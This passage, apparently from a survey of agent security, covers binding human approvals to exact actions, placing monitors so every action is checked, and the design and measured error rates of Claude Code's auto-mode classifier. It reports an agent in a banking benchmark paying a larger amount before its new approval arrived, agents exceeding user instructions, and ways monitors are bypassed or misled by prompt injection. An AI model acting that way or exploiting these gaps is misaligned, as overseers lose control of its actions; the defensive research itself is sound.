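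A blocked agent also has to decide whether to try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small open models different explanations of a block, in cases where no second attempt was safe. When the explanation said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried again 48.2% of the time. With the current record attached instead, the rate fell to 26.6%. When the explanation said that a safety condition had failed, the rate was 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. The guard would stop a repeated attempt anyway, but a clear explanation makes the agent less likely to make one.

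### Acting only if a condition still holds

Moving the last check closer to the action shortens the gap but doesn't remove it. The gap closes only if the system that holds the data tests a condition and makes the change in one step, as a web server does with version tags. The accounts agent would send the payment service a single request to pay the invoice only if it is for less than 600 dollars and the account number still matches the supplier record.

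In Zheng and colleagues' database, such a conditional write took 0.19 milliseconds, slightly less than an unconditional one. Some existing services offer something similar, such as the condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database. Developers have to include these options in the agent's tools, because an agent can't state a condition through a tool that accepts only an invoice number.

If the condition is a version number, the harness should save the number when the agent reads the record. Zheng and colleagues also tried using the number the model wrote in its request. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the version the record reached after a harmful change, so the database accepted the write. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when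 the model supplied the number, and none did when the harness supplied it.

A stated condition protects only against dangers its author foresaw. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition guard let all five through. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record's version. The other two involved data in other tables, and no guard stopped them. A version check can therefore catch a harmful change that nobody foresaw, although it also blocks actions after many harmless ones.

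Conditions that depend on several records need more care. In one experiment, the agent could delete a file only if nothing else referred to it. With this rule in the delete condition, the database refused the deletion whenever a reference already existed. But if another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the deletion still went through in all 100 trials, because the database had tested the condition on a slightly earlier state. Making both programs take the same lock before checking fixed this, and the median deletion time rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. A payment that depends on both an invoice and a supplier record would need the same kind of coordination if the two are stored separately.

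A database cannot test a condition it has no data about. When Zheng and colleagues kept permissions in a separate service and checked them just before the write, 9.1% of writes were unsafe, because someone could withdraw the permission between the check and the write. They suggest that the permission service issue a token for its decision, and that the system making the change validate the token as part of the write.

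Some researchers want to extend this protection to a whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as a limited sequence of an agent's steps that takes permanent effect only if the required conditions hold. Otherwise the system undoes the intermediate effects or compensates for them, for instance by refunding a payment. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that keeps changes reversible and holds back external effects, such as a message to a supplier, until it has validated the whole transaction.

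*Atomix* (2026) points out that restoring a saved state restores the agent's memory but can't retrieve an email or cancel a booking. It adds that checking for stale data isn't enough, because the system must also track everything the transaction has touched and have a rule for when to allow an irreversible action. An accounts agent should therefore do its look-ups and comparisons first and send the payment last. A transaction with many steps also relies on older data, so something relevant is more likely to have changed by the end. The check for stale data would detect the change, but the agent might then have to repeat much of its work.

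Web pages currently offer no general way to combine the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues propose two additions to browsers. One would briefly freeze part of a page, such as the area around a button, while the agent clicks. The other would let the agent submit an action with a precondition, such as the identity of the button, its position and size, or a digest of relevant attributes in the page's structure. The browser would act only if the precondition still held, and would otherwise return an error so the agent could look at the page again.

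Either addition would protect the agent from changes on the page. But the shop's server may raise the price before the page shows the new one, and the browser can't check a price it hasn't received. To enforce a $600 limit, the server has to accept an order that is valid only up to that price.

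## Making an approval apply only to the action that was approved

Before an important payment, the harness can stop and ask a person. In the accounts office, the agent proposes to pay the supplier's 540-dollar invoice, the manager clicks "approve", and the harness records the answer. The simplest record is a single field, approved = true. The field contains nothing about the payment, so it stays true in all of these cases:

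- The agent changes the amount to 640 dollars before the payment goes out.
- The payment names the supplier, and a colleague edits the supplier's account number after the manager's click.
- The payment service responds slowly, so the agent tries again and pays twice.
- The manager withdraws the approval, or loses the authority to give it, while the payment waits in a queue.
- The manager read only the agent's summary, "Pay the supplier's invoice", which left out the amount and the account.

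*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated banking tasks, recorded a case of the first kind. A manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent then found evidence that the amount should be $51,800, requested a new approval, read that the request was still pending, and transferred the larger amount anyway. The manager approved it about three minutes later. Anyone checking only the final records would have found a transfer and a matching approval. The benchmark gave the agent no credit because the approval had to come before the transfer.

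"Approved" means different things in different products. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) compares their documentation. DeepSeek Harness's documentation describes approval for one tool call. OpenAI's Codex can extend an approval to a category of commands for a whole session. In Amazon's AgentCore, a software policy allows the action without any person consenting to it. If a company stores all three as the same flag, it may give an agent more authority than anyone intended when the company switches providers.

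### From a flag to a specific approval

European rules for online payments already address part of this problem. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), the code a customer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. Approvals for agents can apply the same principle to every detail of an action.

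To tie an approval to one action, a program outside the agent's control, often called a gateway, first writes the proposed action in a canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same text. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives an example in which email requests list the recipient, subject and body in different orders but come out identical. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also makes file paths absolute, puts email addresses in lower case, and refuses any input that the tool's definition doesn't include.

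*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every detail to have a definite value at this point. If the agent chooses the account later, that is a different action and needs a new decision. The gateway should therefore replace the supplier's name with an account number before it asks the manager, much as a Unix program replaces a path name with a file descriptor. A later edit to the supplier's record then can't redirect the payment.

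Next, the gateway generates the approval screen from the canonical form, so the manager sees the same amount and account that the payment service will receive. Any explanation from the agent goes in a separate box marked as untrusted. This solves the problem of the incomplete summary, as long as the manager reads the screen.

The gateway then computes a hash of the canonical form and ties the approval to it. If the agent changes 540 to 640, the hash changes and the approval no longer matches. But the hash protects only the details in the canonical form. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) concerns cases in which the approved file stays the same but something else that determines its effect changes.

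The circumstances can also change while the action stays the same. If the company blocks the supplier after the manager approves the payment, the amount and account stay the same. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) therefore proposes an approval token that also contains a hash of the data the decision relied on. If any of that data has changed, the token can't be used, even for the original action. Alternatively, the office could attach narrower conditions, such as requiring that the supplier isn't blocked and that the manager may still approve payments. Choosing between the hash and these conditions involves the same trade-off that Zheng and colleagues measured between version numbers and stated conditions.

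An expiry time prevents the agent from using an old approval months later, and a single-use rule is meant to prevent a second payment. However, *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that an agent that replans, retries or restarts after a crash may obtain a fresh token for the same approval and pay twice, even though each token works only once. The system that issues the tokens therefore has to keep a lasting record of how many times the approved action may still run. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent toolkits and found that in five of the approval mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state of a run also restored the used approval.

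Fatmi's system recognises repeated requests by the hash of their canonical form. When 64 workers sent a million copies of one request, the system never executed the action twice. But two legitimate payments of the same amount to the same account would also look like duplicates unless the canonical form includes something that distinguishes them, such as an invoice number.

Finally, immediately before execution, the gateway compares the action with the approval and marks the approval as used, in one operation. If these steps were separate, two copies of a request could both pass the comparison before the gateway marked the approval. Wu and colleagues tested this with 32 simultaneous requests to use one approval, and exactly one request succeeded in each of 100 trials. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also executes its own stored copy of the action, not the version the agent sends back. The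 supervisor in the Unix case uses the same solution when it copies a file name and opens the file itself.

Using up the approval before the action runs is inconvenient when the action fails. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, a call uses up its permit even if the tool fails. This is deliberate, because a failed response doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the connection drops after the office sends the payment, the supplier may or may not have the money. Majid recommends recording the outcome as unknown and holding back conflicting work until there is evidence of what happened, for instance from looking up the payment at the bank.

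In 2026 tests of released agent products, *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) found that some did not ensure that the action executed was the one approved. Others did, including the OpenAI Agents SDK in an audit by Kodathala and colleagues. Kumar also found that displaying the complete action for approval, then checking at the time of use that the action matched exactly, blocked the tested failures while still letting legitimate actions run.

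Microsoft adopted a design of this kind for its Agent Governance Toolkit on 13 September 2026, according to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). Kodathala and colleagues called it the strongest outside design they tested. It refused an action whose details had changed after approval, and it accepted each approval only once. However, they found a small interpretation conflict, because the toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a verifier written in another programming language. This mismatch would block a legitimate action without letting a wrong one through.

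### What the approver needs to see

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much each part of an approval contributes. They ran one gateway in nine versions, most of which left out one or more protections, and used simulated approvers and language models instead of people. In the version that tied the approval only to a run or session, changed details, a changed target, a repeated action and a permission stretched to a new recipient all succeeded every time. None of them succeeded with the full design. This nearly follows from the design itself, since an approval that names one action can't match another.

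The display matters when the agent describes one action and requests another. In the tests on AgentDojo, the unwanted action went through 54% of the time when the approver read the agent's description, and 3% of the time when the approver read a screen generated from the canonical form. That 3% consisted of actions the company's policy allowed without approval. These figures apply to an approver who carefully compares the screen with the task.

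A different simulated approver always believed the agent's explanation. With this approver, the rate stayed at 54% when the generated screen included the explanation and fell to 5% when the screen omitted it.

How much of the action the screen shows also matters. When descriptions were honest, an approver who sometimes overlooked details let through 20% of the unwanted actions if the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6% if it showed everything. The payee and amount may describe a bank transfer almost completely, but an email has a subject, a text and perhaps more than one recipient.

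Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 current models 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read only the agent's description, and 98% when they read the full screen. In one case, the agent's description left out a second recipient that the user had never asked for. All 15 models approved that request when they read the description and refused it when they read the screen.

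The full screen also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals were an accident of the experiment. The researchers had put placeholder text where a real message would be, and the models gave it as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%, though a fuller screen still gives an approver more to object to.

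Showing the screen on a separate phone instead of the agent's computer made no measurable difference. But no attacker controlled the computer's display in the experiments, so they could not have found the main benefit of a phone. Kodathala and colleagues also used a tool for checking security protocols to prove that an action can run only if the person approved that same action. The proof assumes that the person decides from the generated fields, that only the owner can register the first approval device, and that the page shows the action it sends for signing. The proof needs the last assumption because the phone signs the hash without displaying the action it stands for.

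### Approving the result instead of the request

Even when a request exactly matches its approval, it can have effects that it doesn't mention. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends exactly that update, but a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, also creates a notification. The database reports success, although nobody approved the notification.

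Their system, EffectMatch, ties the approval to the resulting changes. Before execution, the application lists every change the action may leave behind. EffectMatch checks that the approval still fits the current state and that nobody has already used it. It then runs the action inside a database transaction that it holds open, collects all the changes, and compares them with the approved list. If they match, it makes the changes permanent. In the invoice case they don't match, so it undoes both changes and records the rejection, which stops later steps from treating the invoice as paid.

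An approver who reads only the request cannot tell whether the action will have a hidden extra effect. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases with identical requests, where one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect that made it harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 of the requests and withheld approval from 30, so it was right about 8 harmless cases and 30 harmful ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 50%, the highest that Xu's inequality allows when harmless and harmful cases look the same to the monitor. Comparing the results after execution distinguished the harmful case from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

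In the main tests, the researchers introduced missing, repeated, altered or additional changes. On three database tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs, while a rule that examined only the commands accepted them all. On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 faulty results. It was also more tolerant than a check on the calls would be, because it accepted the result when a repeated call left it unchanged, as in 27 of 36 runs.

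A larger test used 206 business tasks. Direct execution saved a wrong result in 354 of 618 runs with a missing change and in 138 of 618 with a repeated one, while EffectMatch saved no wrong results and kept all 618 correct runs. This is weaker evidence about practical use because the researchers took the approved results from earlier correct runs, and an accounts office doesn't have the right answer in advance. Someone has to write rules that work out every permitted change from the request and the current records, as the researchers did by hand for the other fifteen tasks. The agent can't supply the list of permitted changes, since it would then be approving its own work.

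Removing parts of EffectMatch showed that comparing results isn't enough. Without the single-use rule, a repeated request caused a second effect in all 20 trials. A substituted result went through in all 20 when the approval wasn't linked to the particular result the system had checked.

A payment to an outside bank is harder, because the office can't hold it open, inspect it and undo it. In such cases EffectMatch can build the request itself from the approved details, so the agent can't add anything. After sending the request, EffectMatch can only read back what happened and stop dependent work if the result is wrong or unclear.

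### Authority that ends after the approval

If the manager who approved a payment moves to another department while the payment waits in a queue, the payment and its expected result stay the same. The approval therefore needs to be linked to the manager's authority to approve the payment.

Wu and colleagues separate the decision to allow an action from the execution grant, which gives permission to carry it out. A grant begins as "issued" and can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are final. Before using a grant, the system checks that the action, the policies, the evidence and the relevant circumstances have not changed since the decision. Any new version of a policy therefore makes the grant unusable, even if the new version would also allow the action. In 100 trials where a revocation and a use of the same grant arrived together, whichever came first took effect, and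 no action followed a revocation.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses version numbers to cancel many approvals at once. The system determines what an agent may do from its owner's limits, company policy and evidence that the agent is reliable. Whenever these permissions change, the system increases a counter. Each authorization contains the counter's value at the time it was issued, and the gateway rejects it if that value is out of date. For example, the system might authorize a share order under version 41 and queue it. If new evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, the counter moves to 42 and the gateway rejects the queued order without anyone having to find and cancel it.

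In a test with a simulated broker, unusual market conditions reduced the agent's limit from $10,000 to $1,000. In another test, the gateway rejected an outdated authorization before it reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which is unrelated to the agent's authority, did not cancel any authorization.

The design has a second counter for conditions that affect a single action, such as a manager's withdrawal of one approval. The reported scenarios did not test this counter. A short window also remains between the gateway's check and the moment the broker accepts the order. As with conditional writes, this window closes only if the broker checks the version number as part of accepting the order.

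The table sets out how far the researchers have tested the main designs.

| Design | What the approval depends on | Tests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatmi, January | The canonical action, the policy version and the recorded state | Up to a million requests on one computer, run by the system's developer | 2.2 ms per decision |
| Zhang and colleagues, September | The resulting changes, the current state and one use | 206, 12 and 3 tasks with introduced faults; 108 runs with live agents | 1.1 ms on business tasks; a further check of the database's configuration adds about 15 ms |
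| Wu and colleagues, September | The exact action, policies, evidence and circumstances | Mainly a specification; 49 checks and 200 concurrency trials on one small example | No meaningful figure |
| Kodathala and colleagues, October | The canonical action, as the approver saw it | 27,108 scripted trials; 609 AgentDojo cases; 15 models as approvers | 3.5 ms to process the request and 3.4 ms to verify the approval |
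| Shajari, November | The current version of the agent's authority | 48 tests with simulated trading | Under 4 microseconds, in memory and in a different set-up from the trading tests |
| Majid, November | The exact action and current authority, across changes of provider | None; a specification with 13 proposed tests | None |

The times are medians or averages and mostly exclude network delays. They are tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to choose an action, so speed is not a reason to avoid specific approvals. All the designs depend on complete mediation, which means that every action must go through the approval check. If the agent has another password for the payment service, for example, it can pay without approval.

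### When one approval becomes a rule

Many agents offer a button that approves the current action and similar ones in future. The harness then stores a rule, and the rule usually contains less than the person saw. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined how eight coding agents store permissions. Four of them keep rules that allow later actions without asking again:

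| Agent | What the rule keeps | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The opening words of the command | The rest of the command |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the program | Everything the agent asks the program to do |
| Goose | The name of the tool | All the inputs |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | The contents of the files that the command uses |

Of the other four, Cline and Continue use general settings for each capability or tool, OpenHands keeps an approval for the length of a conversation, and Aider stores only refusals.

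If the accounts agent stored rules as Goose does, one approved payment of 540 dollars would permit payments of any amount to any account. A rule that kept the opening words, "pay supplier A", would fix the supplier but leave the amount open. Even an exact rule can cover something new, because a developer who approves a command that runs a project's tests has approved whatever the test files contain whenever the command runs. As the study describes them, none of the four rules records the purpose of the original task.

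The result is a check-to-use gap that can last weeks, because the person checks one action and the agent may later use the permission in a different task. In live tests on three of the agents, permissions left over from earlier harmless tasks raised the success rate of attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average.

### Strict approvals and the number of requests

Agents keep these rules because people don't want to answer the same question repeatedly. Strict binding makes them answer more often. If the agent corrects a typo in the payment reference, the hash changes and the manager has to approve the payment again. If it works through 80 invoices, the manager gets at least 80 requests. An agent that runs overnight can't ask anyone, so it either depends on stored permissions or stops.

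A large number of requests also weakens each approval, because a tired person is more likely to approve requests without reading them. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of requests in any toolkit where they could measure this, and in five of them a single model response produced 20 requests at once. Their gateway allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In tests with a simulated approver, an agent that kept asking for a harmful action succeeded every time without these limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them.

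A limited grant is a compromise between approving one action and approving a whole category. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a grant names one agent, one action and one resource, and has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. The gateway also checks whether anyone has revoked it. If the agent passes the grant to a helper, the helper's grant can't allow more calls or expire later than the agent's.

Kodathala and colleagues let the approver tick "allow similar", but the gateway's rules define what "similar" means. The amount may vary up to a cap and free text up to a length limit, but the recipient, account, web address and file path must stay the same. The grant applies to one tool in one session, with a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. For instance, the manager might allow ten payments to one supplier of up to 600 dollars each, with a maximum total of 3,000. Without that total, the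 same approval could release 6,000. By default, the gateway also requires a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes, regardless of existing grants, so an agent can't avoid a limit by splitting a large payment into small ones.

The effect of a grant depends on how carefully someone approves it. In one test, an agent with permission to email one recipient tried to email another. With a simulated approver who read the main details but sometimes missed a change, offering grants reduced the agent's success rate from 20% to zero. With one who approved 30% of requests without reading them, offering grants raised it from 30% to 70%, because approving a grant without reading it also approves its later uses. The researchers chose these approvers' error rates, so the direction of the results is more informative than the size.

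The agent can also be set up to make fewer requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Prudentia, a system that guides the agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. Majid separates standing permission from approval, so that an employee may submit routine orders within a spending limit and only larger ones need a manager's approval. The accounts office could let the agent pay an invoice without asking when the amount is under 600 dollars and the account has been in the supplier record for some time, and require specific approval for a larger amount or a new account. The approval step would then give no protection against a false invoice for 590 dollars from an established supplier, so the office would need another check for such invoices.

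## Where in the pipeline a monitor must sit

The accounts office could check for a false invoice when it arrives, when the harness puts it into a prompt, or when the agent asks to pay it. The gaps described so far suggest that a monitor should check content after the last step that can alter it, and check an action where the harness dispatches it. The action should have no other way to take effect. The office would therefore check the invoice once it is in the assembled prompt, and the payment once the harness has replaced the supplier's name with an account number.

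A check that comes too early may approve something that later changes. Even a check that works well may never receive the harmful action if there is a path around it.

### Complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the second part of the rule for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might write a program to reach secret files. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that had to be tamper-proof, check every reference a program made to data, devices or other programs, and be small enough to test completely.

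Anderson reasoned that if a system suspends the mechanism for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. One commercial system of the time confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system then had to count as part of the mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test fully. Likewise, if an agent's harness lets certain commands skip the monitor, the list of exempt commands is effectively part of the monitor and needs the same scrutiny.

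Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made complete mediation one of eight design principles. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also sceptical of saving the result of a check to gain speed, because the person's authority might change afterwards. The permissions that coding agents keep after one approval are saved results of this kind.

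Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that designers overlook unwanted paths because people don't normally try to use them, and so nothing goes wrong. Governed MCP, a system that checks an agent's tool calls inside an operating system, is an example. Its first version claimed to check all 123 paths, but *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws that claim and discloses six system-call paths that have no check.

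A single path around a monitor is enough to let an action take effect unchecked. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a system in which every protected action needs a valid permit, and its tests include a deliberate path around the permit check. The action took effect through that path, although every check on the normal route still worked correctly.

### What a monitor can reach from each position

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to list the ways an agent's decision can lead to an effect, and found 15. For example, the agent may call a remote tool, start a program, open a network connection directly, or schedule a job. They then took eight arrangements that companies use, including one with no monitor, and worked out which of the 15 paths each would check.

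| Position of the monitor | Paths checked | What the monitor can read |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway between the harness and remote tools | 1 | The full content of each tool request |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | The same |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools, with direct connections blocked | 3 | The same |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, inputs and session |
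| The harness's permission system and a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | Values of the inputs |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of processes |

These counts leave out paths that a monitor checks only if the company connects the parts in a particular way. Blocking direct network connections closes a path that the gateway can't cover, but it doesn't add a check.

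Five paths bypass monitors at every position below the kernel, so a company can't cover them by combining a gateway with checks in the harness. A built-in tool may work on files directly, without going through the harness's check on calls. The agent may send a request through a helper program on the same machine. A process may keep running after the tool call that started it has ended. A scheduler may run a job later, outside the harness, and even a monitor in the kernel catches the job only if it watches the right operation. A tool server may also send a request back to the harness.

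The first of the five depends on the product. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example, but Anthropic documents permission rules that apply to file edits. A company should therefore trace the paths in its own harness instead of relying on the general table.

Most of the table also rests on analysis of the designs. The researchers' test workload of 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths. They replayed the same actions in each arrangement without a language model, then compared the monitor's log with that of an independent kernel sensor. The results matched the analysis for those four paths, except that the kernel monitor fell short of what its position allowed.

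That monitor, a research system called ActPlane, checked seven of the 15 actions. It missed the other eight, all seven tool calls and one network message, because it had no hook where they passed. In a separate run, the harness's permission system and a gateway checked only those seven tool calls. If their coverage adds up, the three together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination. An action counts as checked if it passed a point where a monitor could refuse it, whether or not the monitor made the right decision.

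A monitor in the kernel gets little information about what an action means. When the accounts agent pays an invoice, the kernel monitor records a connection to the bank's address, but not the amount or the reason. A monitor in the harness can read "pay 540 dollars to this account". However, if the agent starts a script, the harness checks the command that starts it and may never detect what the script does next.

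*AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to give a kernel-level monitor the context it lacks. It pauses each system call before the kernel executes it. When its preset rules don't cover the call, it gives a language model the user's task and the current tool call, and the model judges whether the operation is necessary and safe. The system can then block one harmful operation inside a script and let the others proceed.

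*AgentBouncer* reuses the model's decisions for the rest of the run to avoid asking it thousands of times, and the model can extend an approval from one file to everything in a folder above it. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered result. A folder-wide approval would also cover files added after the model gave it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, combines several checks. It originally asked the user to approve most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of those requests, which suggests many were clicking without reading. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans in August 2026 and later on the rest.

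Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. When a tool returns a file, a web page or the output of a command, a probe scans the result before the model receives it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning. The result still enters the prompt, so the warning helps only if the model acts on it.

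When the model then requests an action, the harness handles it in a fixed order:

1. It applies the rules that the user or company has set, which may allow the action, refuse it or require a person's approval.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without further review, apart from certain sensitive files and the first read outside the folder.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
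4. If the classifier blocks the action, the harness returns the reason to the model, which can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Some details of the current version follow the placement rule closely. Customers can install hooks, pieces of their own code that run around a tool call and can change its inputs. Anthropic says that if a hook changes a call after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the call for lack of a valid verdict. Claude Code also denies an action when the review returns no verdict. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a fail-safe default. They preferred systems that refuse unless they have a reason to allow, because users soon notice a wrongful refusal but may never notice a wrongful permission.

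Permission rules can also let commands bypass the classifier. When auto mode starts, the harness suspends broad rules that would exempt the most dangerous actions from review, such as permission to run any Python command. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, remain in force. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can allow a destructive argument that its author didn't foresee. A setting closes this gap by sending nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

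An optional feature called Code Mode creates a larger exception. The model writes a program that calls several tools, and the classifier reviews the program once, before it runs, but doesn't review the individual calls. If an accounts agent worked this way, the classifier could approve a payment program before the program had looked up which account to pay. Fixed rules still apply to the individual calls, so the office could require a person to approve each payment.

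A similar gap can arise with scripts. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge a script by what it does, using the text that the agent wrote earlier in the session. If another program edited the script before it ran, the classifier would have judged an old version.

### What the classifier is allowed to read

The classifier sits where the harness dispatches actions, but it reads only part of the agent's prompt. In its standard form, it receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple look-ups. Claude Code removes the tool results and everything the agent has written in its own words.

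Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier because prompt injections usually arrive in them, and one hidden instruction could influence both the agent and the classifier if they read the same page. Anthropic also withholds the agent's text because the agent might argue the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. The simulated approvers in Kodathala and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake when they relied on an agent's description of what it was doing.

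Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier received the agent's text and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The restriction makes it harder to determine where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. In the accounts office, the classifier would receive the payment but not the supplier record that gave the account number. If a correct payment and a mistaken one look the same from the messages and tool calls, Xu's inequality applies, and no classifier with this input can distinguish them.

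Software repositories present the same difficulty. The same command can send code to a private repository, which is routine, or to a public one, which may be a serious leak. A command that resets a project to its last saved version is harmless if the developer has saved everything, but otherwise it destroys the unsaved work.

In a two-week test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, mainly whether a repository was public and whether it held unsaved work, and added rules for handling sensitive data. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets,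 the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures don't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

The harness gives the classifier this information. Just before a command that could discard work, Claude Code checks the project's state itself and reports to the classifier what kinds of unsaved changes exist. The agent doesn't supply the report, and its limited form leaves little room for hidden instructions. An accounts office could do the same by having the harness fetch the account number from the supplier record and show it to the monitor beside the proposed payment. A short window remains in both cases, since the files or the record can change after the harness reads them.

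The classifier can also lose information during a long session. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions, but it rereads the conversation at each check to find this limit. If compaction removes the message, the limit may be lost too. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

### Handing work to another agent

When an agent passes a task to a helper, which Anthropic calls a subagent, the helper receives the agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be. Suppose the manager asks only for a summary of unpaid invoices, but the main agent tells a helper to pay them. A monitor that watched only the helper would see a clear instruction to pay and payments that matched it.

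Claude Code's auto mode checks a task before the helper agent starts, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for and refuse the handoff. While the helper works, its actions go through the same steps as the main agent's, and Claude Code ignores any permission mode in the helper's definition that might loosen them.

The third check comes when the helper finishes. The classifier reviews the helper's actions and final report before the main agent reads the report, because a helper that started with a harmless task may have read an injection along the way. This check can add a warning but can't block the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent receives the report with a note to verify the work. A bad report could still influence the main agent, but any action that followed would go through the usual steps.

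Auto mode covers a handoff that input guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK miss, but only if the main agent's messages and tool calls pass through the harness. If the agent starts a helper another way, such as by running a separate program on the same machine, the helper might run without any of the three checks. Under auto mode's default rules, the classifier should block the launch of agents that run without approval or a sandbox.

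### Error rates and comparisons with people

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about only the actions the first flags. Anthropic tested both stages on tool calls from its own employees, on real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, and on generated attempts to exfiltrate data.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 | Harmful actions missed, of 52 real cases | Harmful actions missed, of 1,000 generated cases |
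|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false positives, but it also lets through some actions that the first stage rightly stopped. The 17% false negative rate means that about nine of the 52 real cases were missed. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared repository. Moving the classifier to a better point in the pipeline wouldn't correct this mistake, because it already had the relevant message and command.

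Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

Of the 143 commands people caught, the classifier missed six. If people had behaved the same way with the classifier in place, their review would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The study probably understates how carefully people protect their own work, since the testers worked in an environment where mistakes would not harm them. Still, a rate of 17% near the start suggests that tiredness is only part of the problem. People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject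 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

Real sessions give weaker evidence in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

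An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs reported no successes in 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of what auto mode adds, because attacks on Claude models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a few five-run tests, and that Anthropic responded by calling the classifier a best-effort measure and saying the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with network access control.

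Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. The tester study gives reason to doubt that a person who has been clicking through requests all day would review such changes well, so these reviews need to be rare and separate from routine approvals.

### When the verdict arrives

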